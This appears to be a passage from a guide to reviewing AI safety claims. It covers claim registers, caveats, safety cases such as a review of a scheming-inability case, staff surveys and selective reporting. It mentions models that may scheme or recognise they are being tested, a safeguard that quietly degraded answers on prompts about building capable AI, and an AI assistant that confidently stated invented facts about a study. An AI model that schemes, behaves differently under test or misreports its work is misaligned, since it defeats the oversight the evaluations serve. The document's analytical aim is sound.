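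They made up an example inventory for a model named Frontier-7B. Its second entry reads that safety training "reduces refusal-rate" on a public set of dangerous prompts from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The difference of 23 percentage points is correct and lies inside the stated 95% interval of 19.4 to 26.7, so a check of the arithmetic would miss the error. "Reduces" is presumably a slip for "raises", because the training is meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Someone who trusted the verb would conclude that the training had made the model less safe. A reviewer can catch such slips by checking, for every number, whether higher or lower is better and whether the wording is consistent with that.

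The example has other problems. The title of the imaginary paper claims that training reduces the model's help to weapon-makers to below a danger threshold. The first entry gives only the level after training, so none of the three entries shown covers the reduction. The scope statement for that entry also lists the AI judge's error rate as not estimated, although the review panel's statement on the same claim gives the judge's disagreement with human graders as about 8%, based on a sample of 200 prompts. The people who wrote the example left in these problems while trying to demonstrate good practice, which is a reason to have someone else read the register.

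### Ledgers that tie numbers to files

A developer can automate part of the tracing. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested AI agents from six companies on questions about a collection of financial documents. The agents worked first with only the relevant files, then with those files mixed in with many others. The study's claim ledger has 420 rows. Each row gives an identifier, the sentence, the type of claim, and the source file and the place in it, and has fields for who produced the value, who verified it and when.

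A script opened every source file at the stated place and found the right value in all 420 cases. It also regenerated ten output files from the stored results and got exact copies. Sánchez discloses that, as of September 2026, nobody other than the author had signed off the rows. The program that builds the ledger never marks a row as verified, so "verified" can't become the default.

The script's perfect score shows only that Sánchez copied the numbers correctly. A human review of the grading found that some of them were wrong, which a check against the source files would not reveal. For one question, the answer key required a detail that the question didn't ask for. The grader accepted 12 of 36 answers, all from three companies whose models happened to include the detail, and gave the other three companies zero.

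Sánchez also ruled two of the 41 questions defective. The fall in accuracy when the files were buried was statistically clear for four of the six companies with all 41 questions included, but for only two companies with the defective questions removed. The ledger could not have revealed this, because it traces values to files and the fault was in the questions.

The ledger also covers less than the paper's main text suggests. According to the main text, it maps each sentence and table cell to a file. But the 415 numbers and 5 exclusions counted in the appendix all come from tables, so the prose claims have no rows. The differences in accuracy between the two conditions, which are the study's main result, also have no rows. They come from a file that is not among the six the ledger draws on.

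### Why comparisons need their own entry

A difference between two numbers can mislead even when both numbers are right. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, against 52.3 for the baseline, a gain of 5.8 points. The agent's files confirm both scores. But the new method ran on the current test data and the baseline on an older or mismatched version, so some or all of the gain may come from the different test data.

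Qian and Ge split the report into three claims, one for each score and one for the gain, and record that the gain depends on both scores. The gain also depends on both runs having used the same test data, which the scores can't show, so its evidence has to include the two configuration files. A reviewer who has no separate entry for the gain may rerun the new method, get 58.1 again and assume the gain is confirmed without checking the test data.

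The filter's sales page might compare it with another product, though the announcement doesn't. The claim "Catches twice as many attacks as the leading filter" would need three entries and proof that both filters were tested on the same prompts. The developer would also have to show that it had set up the rival's filter properly.

### What to check first

The same example suggests how to order the checks. Comparing the two configuration files takes about three seconds. Reproducing the result takes roughly 40 minutes on a graphics processor, and it wouldn't have exposed the flaw in this case. Qian and Ge offer these times as illustrations, but a gap of that size is plausible. If machine time and the reviewer's time count equally, the rerun takes 800 times as long, so it should come first only if it is more than 800 times as likely to expose a serious flaw.

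A reasonable order for the checks takes into account how likely each one is to find a problem, how much of the announcement depends on the claim, and how much work the check takes. For the filter, F5 comes first because it is the claim a buyer is most likely to act on, and a reviewer can establish in a minute that there are no deployment data. F3 is next because checking it requires only the settings files. Counting the blocked prompts for F1 and F2 is quick if the logs are in order, while reading 300 sessions for F4 could take days. A full rerun can wait until the wording is close to final, because the developer may delete some of the numbers before then.

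Quick checks alone are not enough. Qian and Ge warn that the system under review often produces the records used to check it, and that these records can come to look auditable without becoming more truthful. A developer who knows that the reviewer only compares settings files will make sure they agree. The reviewer should keep time for at least one time-consuming check and choose it without telling the developer in advance.

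Qian and Ge also want auditors to declare their rules of evidence before they start. Otherwise, two reviewers may both mark a claim "verified" when one has read a log and the other has rerun the test. A short note at the top of the register can define each status. The statuses should include "not checked", so that a claim the reviewer never reached doesn't look like one that passed.

### Breaking a large claim into smaller ones

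A claim such as "ready for production" is too broad to check directly against a log. A developer can defend it with a safety case, which divides the claim into subclaims until each is small enough to test. One common format consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Each time the developer divides a claim, they must include an argument that the subclaims together are enough to establish it. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine a claim or an argument if justified.

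For the filter, the large claim might be that it is good enough to protect agents that draft meeting notes. The subclaims could be that attacks on those agents resemble the 500 test prompts, that an agent can do little damage when the filter misses an attack, that staff can tolerate the false alarms, and that somebody will notice if the block rate drops. The developer has evidence for only part of this. To justify the word "ready", it would also need to argue that these four subclaims are enough to support the large claim.

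Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the structure on a larger scale. Its top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, had goals its developers did not intend. One branch supports the claim that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The other supports the claim that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. The logic is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities, lacking either rules it out. The top claim therefore depends on whether these two supporting claims are true.

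*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that the developer show that both abilities are absent. If the case relies on the absence of only one, a single mistaken test result could invalidate it.

### What the DeepMind review found missing

Before weighing any test results, the review team tried to establish what the safety case's top claim covered, but couldn't because the document did not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had deliberately left the exact threshold open and called it a question for society. To continue, the team wrote its own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A different team could have chosen another threshold and reached a different verdict on the same document.

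It was also unclear which system the claim was about. "AI model" could mean the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails. The tests mainly covered the language model alone, and a model with tools may be able to do more.

The setting was "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The safety case did not specify which teams would use the model, what work they would do with it, or who would supervise them.

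The safety case covered "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but it named no measurable change that would end its validity sooner. The team considered this a fundamental weakness because the safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities. Some of these, such as planning and awareness of context, also make a product more useful, so the company would be working to improve them.

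These criticisms assume that the safety case was meant to justify a release. The team could not confirm this, and a research paper can reasonably leave a term undefined. The team also found this safety case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, so the company was directing readers to it for information about the model's safety. The filter's announcement can't be excused in this way, and it leaves the same four points unspecified: what counts as harm, which configuration it describes, which agents the filter protects and how long the claim holds.

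Parts of the team's method would suit a much smaller review. All six members read the document separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing it, which kept the first speaker from setting the agenda. Two of them then each took one branch of the argument and criticised the other's work. At the end, the team returned to the first lists and found doubts that nobody had pursued. One was that the safety case covered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. First impressions are harder to lose if the reviewer enters them in the register as open questions.

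### Testing whether an evidence entry is complete

A file name in the evidence field shows the reviewer where to look, but the file may omit much of what a reader needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that reviewers can use to check for such omissions. They wrote it, with feedback from 23 outside experts, for benchmark tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the baseline for comparison and the interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest.

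Many of the criteria carry over to the filter. The developer passes the simplest one as soon as it states that there were 500 attack prompts. It would then have to answer questions such as these:

- Which exact version of the filter did the developer test?
- Which other safeguards were switched on in the 300 sessions?
- Who decided that a prompt was an attack, and did a second person agree?
- Does 490 come from one run or from an average of several?
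- What result would have counted against the claim, and did the developer decide this before testing?

One criterion requires a report to give the results of important variations on the test conditions or state that nobody tried any. The filter's developer would have to mention the other nine configurations or falsely state in writing that nobody tried any.

McCaslin and colleagues count only information that appears in the report itself. If a company's report leaves out human scores that appear in the benchmark's original paper, the company gets no credit for them. A link to the paper is a poor substitute because readers often don't follow links, and the paper may describe a different version of the test. Each evidence entry in the register should likewise make sense to someone who has only the register and the files it names.

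To check that people who did not write the standard could use it, McCaslin and colleagues also had five people score two recent model reports with a late draft of the standard, and then clarified the wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports that leading developers had issued before the standard existed against its recommendations, partly to learn which ones are hard to follow.

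A high score shows that a developer has described its test well, but the test may still be poor. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Samadi addresses this by assessing documentation separately from confidence in the evidence. To score documentation, the reviewer rates eight categories from 0 to 4. Each category has a weight, and the weights add up to 100. The reviewer multiplies each weight by the rating divided by 4, then adds up the results. The category for safeguards and remaining risk has the largest weight, 18, so a rating of 2 there contributes 9 points. Confidence in the evidence is labelled high, medium or low.

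The weights are approximate, as Samadi acknowledges, so the total means little on its own. The separate label is more useful for a small register because it lets a reviewer record that the developer documented the 300 sessions thoroughly, but that the sessions are still weak evidence for a claim of "never".

### How registers fail

The most basic failure is leaving a claim out of the register, and registers built around numbers are prone to it. While preparing the study of financial documents, Sánchez used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. In one session the model produced accurate tables of results along with three false statements about the study, including an invented purpose for one of the study's scripts. The false statements sounded as confident as the true ones. Sánchez noticed them because the model's account of the study's design was inconsistent, and then checked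 the source documents. A review based on a register of figures alone would have passed that session's output, though this single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

Comparing two separate lists gives a rough estimate of how many claims are missing from both. Suppose the developer lists 20 claims and the reviewer lists 18, with 15 on both lists. The reviewer has found three quarters of the developer's claims. If the reviewer has also found three quarters of all claims, there are about 24 in total, so the merged list of 23 is missing about one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. For claims, the estimate is probably too low, because two people tend to notice the same obvious claims and overlook the same subtle ones.

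A register can also list plenty of evidence that doesn't support the claims as worded. The DeepMind safety case included the premise that a model needs at least basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm. It labelled this premise as expert consensus and cited two sources. The review team read both and found that one also discusses ways for AI systems to go wrong without such awareness, which the safety case did not mention. The safety case labelled the evidence for another premise, that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, as "threat modelling and examples", but the team found only a short paragraph of assertion.

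Counting pieces of evidence can mislead in the same way. The safety case used eleven tasks to test the model's awareness of its situation, but nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish without changing a configuration file. The team estimated that the eleven tasks amounted to about three distinct tests. The filter's 500 prompts need the same check, because 500 rewordings of one trick would be much weaker evidence than 500 different attacks. To guard against both problems, the reviewer can open each source, write down the strongest statement it supports, and only then compare that statement with the claim.

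A conclusion with no argument is the hardest failure to see, because the entry looks complete. In several places, the DeepMind safety case attached test results to a claim without explaining why they supported it. One such claim was that the test tasks reflected the stealth a model would need in the real world. The team judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The safety case gave no argument connecting the two, though one might exist.

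The filter's developer could make the same mistake by entering the 300 harmless sessions as evidence for F5. With the evidence field filled in, a hurried reviewer might change the status. It is better to ask the claim's owner to finish a sentence that begins "This is enough because". For F5, the product manager would have to explain why 300 test sessions show what will happen when customers start using the filter.

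## Judging whether the caveats are sufficient

A developer can fill in every row of the claim register's caveats column without making any claim fit to publish. For example, a buyer who reads "Results may vary" or "based on internal testing" under "Blocks 98% of attacks" still doesn't know how many attacks will get through.

A caveat is sufficient if it meets four conditions:

- It names a specific limit, such as the kinds of attack that the developer tested.
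- It tells readers how far the limit could move the result, or admits that nobody knows.
- It stands where people will read the claim.
- The claim is still true once the reader has taken the caveat into account.

A reviewer can check whether a caveat is specific by imagining it under a competitor's announcement. A specific caveat, such as "the best of ten configurations", would not fit there, whereas "results may vary" would fit just as well and so gives readers no information about this filter.

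Developers can easily overlook that the claim must still be true. If the filter's developer printed the register's interval for false alarms, 0.4% to 1.6%, directly beneath "under 1% false alarms", the caveat would be specific, quantified and in the right place, but it would contradict the headline. The developer would have to change the headline but could keep the interval.

### The rule in US advertising law

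The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, applies much the same rule. According to its staff guide to online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), a disclosure can narrow a claim that would otherwise mislead, but it "cannot cure a false claim". If the small print contradicts an important claim, the advertiser must rewrite the claim. In another guide, the FTC is slightly less strict, warning that a disclaimer alone "usually is not enough". Reviewers should use the stricter version, because only a lawyer could judge the exceptions.

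FTC staff also prefer advertisers to build the limit into the claim itself. Otherwise, it should be as close to the claim as possible, where customers will see it before they decide to buy, and not in the terms of use. If an advert has no room for a clear disclosure that it needs, the company shouldn't run the advert. The FTC ultimately judges a disclosure by whether the information actually reaches people.

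The same guide requires evidence for every reasonable reading of an advert. For the filter, that includes the broad reading of "attacks", which the 500 test prompts can't support. A reviewer can use the guide's standards, but it is about advertising to consumers and offers no protection from liability, so a lawyer would have to say how it applies to a filter sold to companies.

In April 2025 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

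*Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (FTC, 2025) describes an advert in which Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs. A caveat would not have fixed the advert, because a footnote reading "designed for academic writing" would have contradicted the claim. Workado could have made a narrower claim about academic writing, if it had evidence for one.

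The 53% figure needs a caveat too. In its announcement, the FTC called it accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the later analysis, the FTC described it as accuracy on non-academic text written by AI. If the test contained no human writing, 53% is a detection rate and the comparison with a coin toss doesn't follow. A detector that flagged 53% of AI-written text and only 1% of human writing would be quite useful. Either way, the figure still counts against the 98% claim, because a tool that catches 53% of AI-written text can be at most 76.5% accurate on an equal mix of AI and human writing, even if it never flags human writing.

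The FTC approved the final order after considering two public comments. Workado may now make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. Within a day of making such a claim, it must also describe the evidence on its product web pages, which is close to publishing a row of the claim register.

### Scope statements

Many caveats exist only because the original claim left out what the developer tested. A scope statement supplies this from the start. Vishwarupe and colleagues want one for each safety claim in a paper, in four parts:

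- The system. Authors state whether they tested a version from the middle of training, the launch version, a version with weakened refusals, a stand-in for the product or the product itself.
- The environment. The test may have run offline, in live use or in a protected copy alongside live use.
- The components. These include the method for drawing out the model's abilities, the scoring, any monitoring and any referral to a human.
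- The uncertainty. Real use may differ from the test, an AI judge may score answers wrongly, and the model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

If the scope statement is inadequate, the claim counts as "scope-limited" however openly the authors share their evidence.

The filter's register already covers most of this, but the developer would have to add which other safeguards were running during the 300 sessions.

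In the invented Frontier-7B example, the review panel accepts the submission's main claim, within its stated scope, that the model stays below the weapons threshold on 2,400 prompts. The panel adds three caveats. The AI judge and human graders disagreed 8% of the time, the test gave the model no agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), and nobody checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

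The caveat about agents is the most useful because the panel uses it to limit the claim to use without agents. The caveat about the judge gives the size of the disagreement but not its effect on the result, and the panel notes that the threshold calculation does not account for it. At a rate of 8%, the judge would have misjudged about 192 of the 2,400 answers. These errors would roughly cancel out if they were equally common in both directions, but if the judge always erred towards "safe", a measured rate of 3% dangerous answers could really be 11%. The 8% comes from a sample of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. A reviewer should ask for the 16 or so disagreements to be sorted by direction, which would take perhaps an hour.

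The model may have recognised the test, and nobody can measure how much that affected the results without another experiment, but the paper could at least state the likely direction of the effect. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might hold back, so the true risk would be higher than measured. The testers had also weakened the model's refusals and switched off its safeguards, which would make the measured risk higher than in ordinary use. Readers can't weigh these effects against each other if the paper lists them simply as limitations.

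The caveats are poorly placed in an appendix, and the public summary describes them as "three minor adequacy gaps". The paper's title doesn't mention agents, so a company building them could take it as reassurance about the use that the panel excluded. The panel asks for a statement limiting the scope, but for this claim that limit belongs in the title.

Another claim in the same submission is a better model. It is that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation in incidents, and the same sentence includes the caveat that this is context and doesn't justify a release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling", or reducing a conclusion to what the accessible evidence can support. The filter's developer could treat its 300 harmless sessions the same way.

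### The staff survey in Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research to be very low. It based much of its case on a staff survey because its tests were becoming too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have ruled out the model's equivalence to an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613.

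Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical staff whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could replace such a researcher within three months. It summarised their answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR obtained the survey questions and some details of the follow-up, and these make the result look much weaker. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 2% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Five of the 16 respondents first chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five. It explained in the model's system card, a separate document, that they had been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this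 person "was clearly answering something different", but counted them in the "none".

METR proposed a more accurate sentence saying that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. This corrects the count and takes 30 words instead of 13. It still omits that nearly a third of the group had first given another answer, which readers would probably want to know.

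METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to make clear that a respondent had never given a direct answer and to describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest." The survey had asked about modest improvements, and without that word the report implied that staff had ruled out success even after a major engineering effort.

Although Anthropic disclosed the 50% figure beside the result, in its description of the survey, "under 50%" can't support "very low", however the caveat is worded or placed. METR recommended changing the survey itself, either by adding an option such as "<1% chance" or by letting people enter any percentage. When a caveat shows that the evidence is this much weaker than the claim, the developer needs to collect better evidence or make a weaker claim.

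The follow-up was also one-sided because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. Any reassuring answer that came from misreading the question went uncorrected. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. The filter's developer would make the same mistake by rechecking only the ten missed prompts, deciding that two weren't attacks, and announcing 490 out of 498.

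SmarterX, a trade blog, dropped another qualification when it repeated the claim. It told readers that none of the 16 believed the model could be a drop-in replacement within three months, leaving out the 50% threshold. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic's sentence would have been accurate, but SmarterX's readers would have been misled.

The February conclusion also applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By August, Anthropic was seeing signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Any quotation of the February figure therefore needs to include the model's name.

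### A reassuring summary

Caveats can be accurate and complete but still too far from the claim they qualify. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Anthropic reported several declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The system card is a technical report that Anthropic published in June 2026 for two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners. Simula examined the documentation and did not test the models.

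The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bears this out in part:

| Topic | Simula's finding | Anthropic's executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | The model handles these risks less well | Similar to earlier models in general, with "some regressions" that new instructions on claude.ai largely dealt with |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | The model and its safeguards block fewer attacks | Broadly comparable to two earlier models on attacks against agents, and the best result yet on one outside benchmark |
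| Safety research | In UK government tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely to compromise it than older versions | No mention |

The complaint is strongest on safety research. The card's section on the UK institute's alignment testing starts on page 129. Someone who reads only the summary learns that the model's behaviour is "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's, and left the details to the card.

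Simula's complaint is weaker on self-harm, because Anthropic uses the word "regressions" in the summary. On prompt injection, both descriptions could be fair, because Anthropic reports that the model's scores on coding and computer-use safety were better than one earlier model's and worse than the other's.

Simula's "seven times" claim would fail the same test. Its article gives neither the underlying rates nor the names of the older versions, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% means something very different from a rise from 10% to 70%. In Anthropic's favour, Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about model comparisons and test material that had leaked into training data. The article mentions no reply from Anthropic.

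Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some tasks without telling users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 initially did this when a prompt concerned building highly capable AI. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the system card. A LessWrong post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, says it affected 0.03% of queries, and calls that low rate good but complains that Anthropic buried the disclosure. The caveat was specific and quantified, but it was in a document of more than 300 pages, and users could not tell which of their answers it applied to. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed the safeguard to send such prompts to an Opus model, so the criticism applies to the original version.

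Summaries can also overstate risk. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the card's executive summary, which for 16 days had given the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", Anthropic's assessment in the body of the card. A reviewer should therefore compare every line of a summary, including the unflattering ones, with the section it summarizes.

### Do readers notice caveats?

The best experiments come from medicine, and their results are mixed. In a 2014 trial, Boutron and colleagues gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer studies whose main result was not statistically significant. Half read the original abstract, which made the findings sound better than they were, and half read a version rewritten to remove that slant. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect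 could be very small.

Shinohara and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2017 with 567 primary care doctors in Japan and found almost no difference in how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was. Perhaps those doctors relied on the numbers rather than the conclusion. Neither trial justifies confidence that expert readers will correct an overstated claim, and most people who buy a filter will have less practice at spotting one than a doctor reading a trial.

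Press releases are a closer comparison for the filter's announcement. In a trial published in 2019, Adams and colleagues worked with nine British press offices on 312 health press releases. They randomly assigned some releases to have headlines that matched the strength of the evidence, and some to include an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices didn't always accept the changes. When the releases were compared by assignment, regardless of whether the changes were made, the statements had no clear effect on the news.

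About 20% of news stories carried the statement when the press release actually sent out included it, and none did when the release left it out. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it didn't. These comparisons are not randomized, and the more careful press offices may also have dealt with more careful journalists. They still suggest that a limit in the headline is more likely to survive than one in a separate sentence, which is consistent with the FTC's preference for building limits into the claim. More cautiously worded releases did not get less coverage.

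A reviewer can run a rough test in an afternoon to see whether readers notice the caveats. The reviewer shows the announcement for a minute to five people who haven't worked on the filter, takes it away, and asks what share of attacks the filter will stop. If most of them answer "98%", they have missed the caveats. This kind of test can't settle what buyers of AI safety tools will notice.

### When there are too many caveats

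Developers may object that a reviewer can always think of another limit, and that after enough rounds the announcement will have so many caveats that nobody reads them. This is a real danger, and a developer can even exploit it by hiding one damaging limit among twenty harmless ones. A 300-page system card has room for every caveat, but its length makes the important ones harder to find.

A caveat belongs beside the claim only if it could change what a reader does. The best-of-ten selection and the lack of any data from real use both belong there, since either could lead a buyer to test the filter before relying on it. The choice of formula for the confidence interval can stay in the register, with a clearly labelled link from the announcement.

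When choosing which limitations to state, the developer has an interest in leaving out the worst one. The reviewer should therefore rank the limitations by how much each could change the result, and object if the developer omits one near the top. Two reviewers might rank them differently, particularly when nobody knows how large the effects are, so the verdict should record which limitations the reviewer considered but left for the register.

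A claim that needs five caveats is usually too broad. For example, "Blocks 98% of attacks" needs caveats about the kinds of attack, the configuration and the setting. "Blocked 490 of 500 attack prompts in our tests" states the setting and no longer covers attacks in general. Narrowing the claim shortens the announcement, so it is better than adding caveats whenever the developer will accept it.

### Rewriting one of the filter's caveats

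Suppose the developer has put this line under "Blocks 98% of attacks":

> Figures are based on internal testing. Real-world performance may vary.

The line is in the right place, but it would suit almost any product and gives no idea of how much performance may vary. It also leaves standing a claim about all attacks that the developer can't support. The reviewer sends back these objections, and the developer replaces both the headline and the caveat:

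> In our tests, the filter blocked 490 of 500 attack prompts (98%). This was the best result from ten configurations, so a new test would probably give a lower figure, perhaps around 97%. We don't know how well the filter works against other kinds of attack or in real use.

The 97% is a rough estimate. If all ten configurations were equally good and the developer had tested each on its own 500 prompts, a true block rate of about 97% would be enough for the highest-scoring one to reach 98% by chance. A filter that misses 3% of attacks lets through 50% more than one that misses 2%. The developer should replace the estimate once the reviewer has seen the results for the other nine configurations.

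Where there is room for only one line, as in a social media post, the developer could write "Blocked 490 of 500 attack prompts in our tests, the best of ten configurations" and link to the rest. If even that is too long, the developer should leave the figure out.

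## Checking that negative results are complete

The caveat "the best of ten configurations" is accurate only if the developer tried exactly ten. The reviewer has only the developer's word for that number. If the developer had tried thirty, the announcement and the winning configuration's test logs would look the same. This makes completeness the hardest thing to check. For other claims, the reviewer compares a sentence with a file, but here the developer may have deleted the file or never mentioned it.

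A negative result is a test, run or version that failed, showed no effect or went against the claim. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

### What can be missing

For the filter, the reviewer should look for five kinds of missing result:

- Failed runs. A test crashed, and the developer repeated it until it finished. If difficult prompts caused the crashes, the finished run may flatter the filter.
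- Abandoned versions, such as the nine other configurations.
- Dropped test sets. The filter did badly on a second collection of attacks, and the developer decided that the collection was unrepresentative.
- Excluded items. Someone removed prompts from the test because they "weren't really attacks".
- Results with or without the safeguard. The developer reports what agents did with the filter on, but not what they did with it off.

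Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a web article from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that in early 2025 most AI companies reported tests for dangerous abilities from either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but not for the safeguarded models. Google reported results only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5.

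Those models are now old, and Anthropic, at least, has changed its practice. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers one model with and without extra safeguards. But the reason for wanting both results still holds. In tests by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky.

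A developer can also mention a test and leave out the score. In its 2026 sabotage risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had not drawn out Claude Opus 4.6's full ability on one test, and did not give the score. When METR asked, Anthropic confirmed privately that the score was low. The test measured skill at subversion, so a low score was reassuring, which shows that not every omission is self-serving.

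### What regulators' files revealed about drug trials

Nobody can count missing results without a complete list of studies to compare against. Medicine has such a list for some drugs, because a company that wants a drug approved in the US must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials of it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the trial plans before the trials begin.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. Of 74 trials, 31% were unpublished. According to a later review, *Reporting bias in medical research*, companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, but 22 of the 36 others were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals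 would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

The same group later examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). Companies had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 unfavourable ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). Published papers also exaggerated the drugs' benefit by less, 0.05 on a standardised scale compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The exaggeration almost entirely disappeared when the comparison covered only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

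This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug. Laws requiring companies to register trials and report results probably helped. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have led to much of the improvement even without those laws.

Published papers can also hide negative results, so looking only for unpublished trials would miss some of them. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable. Companies left 27 of these unpublished, made 10 look positive by omitting or switching outcomes, and published 5 with abstracts claiming that the treatment worked. The other 10 were published without distortion. In the filter's case, switching outcomes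 would mean planning to measure how often agents cause harm and then reporting how many prompts the filter blocked.

The FDA can catch missing negative results because it doesn't write the papers and its records predate the results. AI safety tools have no such register, so the reviewer has to assemble a substitute from whatever records exist.

### How much the best of ten gains by luck

Suppose each of the filter's ten configurations truly blocks 96% of attacks like those in the test. The developer tests each on 500 prompts, and the configurations' errors are independent. The best score will be higher than 96% purely by chance, and the reviewer can calculate by how much:

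1. The standard error of each score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 500), or about 0.88 percentage points.
2. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean.
3. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 1.35 points, so the expected best score is roughly 97.3%.

An exact calculation, without the bell curve, also gives 97.3%.

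A fresh test set removes the gain. The developer picks the winner, freezes it, and tests it once on 500 new prompts. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so its expected score falls back to 96%. The new prompts have to come from the same kind of source as the old ones, or a lower score might only mean the new ones were harder. The developer also has to publish the second score, whatever it is. Trying another configuration on the same new prompts would start the selection again. In March 2026, METR similarly recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve a model.

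Real configurations probably don't all have the same block rate. If their true rates varied as much as chance moves the scores, and still averaged 96%, the top-scoring one would score about 97.9% but truly block about 97%. A fresh test would then show about half of its original gain over the average. The developer reported almost exactly 97.9%, so the earlier caveat's guess of "around 97%" still looks reasonable.

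The errors probably aren't independent either. Developers usually test every configuration on the same prompts, and similar configurations tend to miss the same ones, which reduces the gain from luck. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the gain in the 96% example falls from 1.35 points to about 0.95. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 correlated model variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

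Tuning can have the opposite effect. If the developer read the missed prompts after each test and changed the filter to catch them, the later configurations would be partly fitted to the test. The gain could then be much larger than 1.35 points, and none of these formulas would apply. The reviewer should therefore ask how many configurations there were and how the developer arrived at each one.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

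The best-known dispute about this kind of selection in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers and the votes determine a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the site before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the first three months of 2025. The site published a score only for a version that the company released. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

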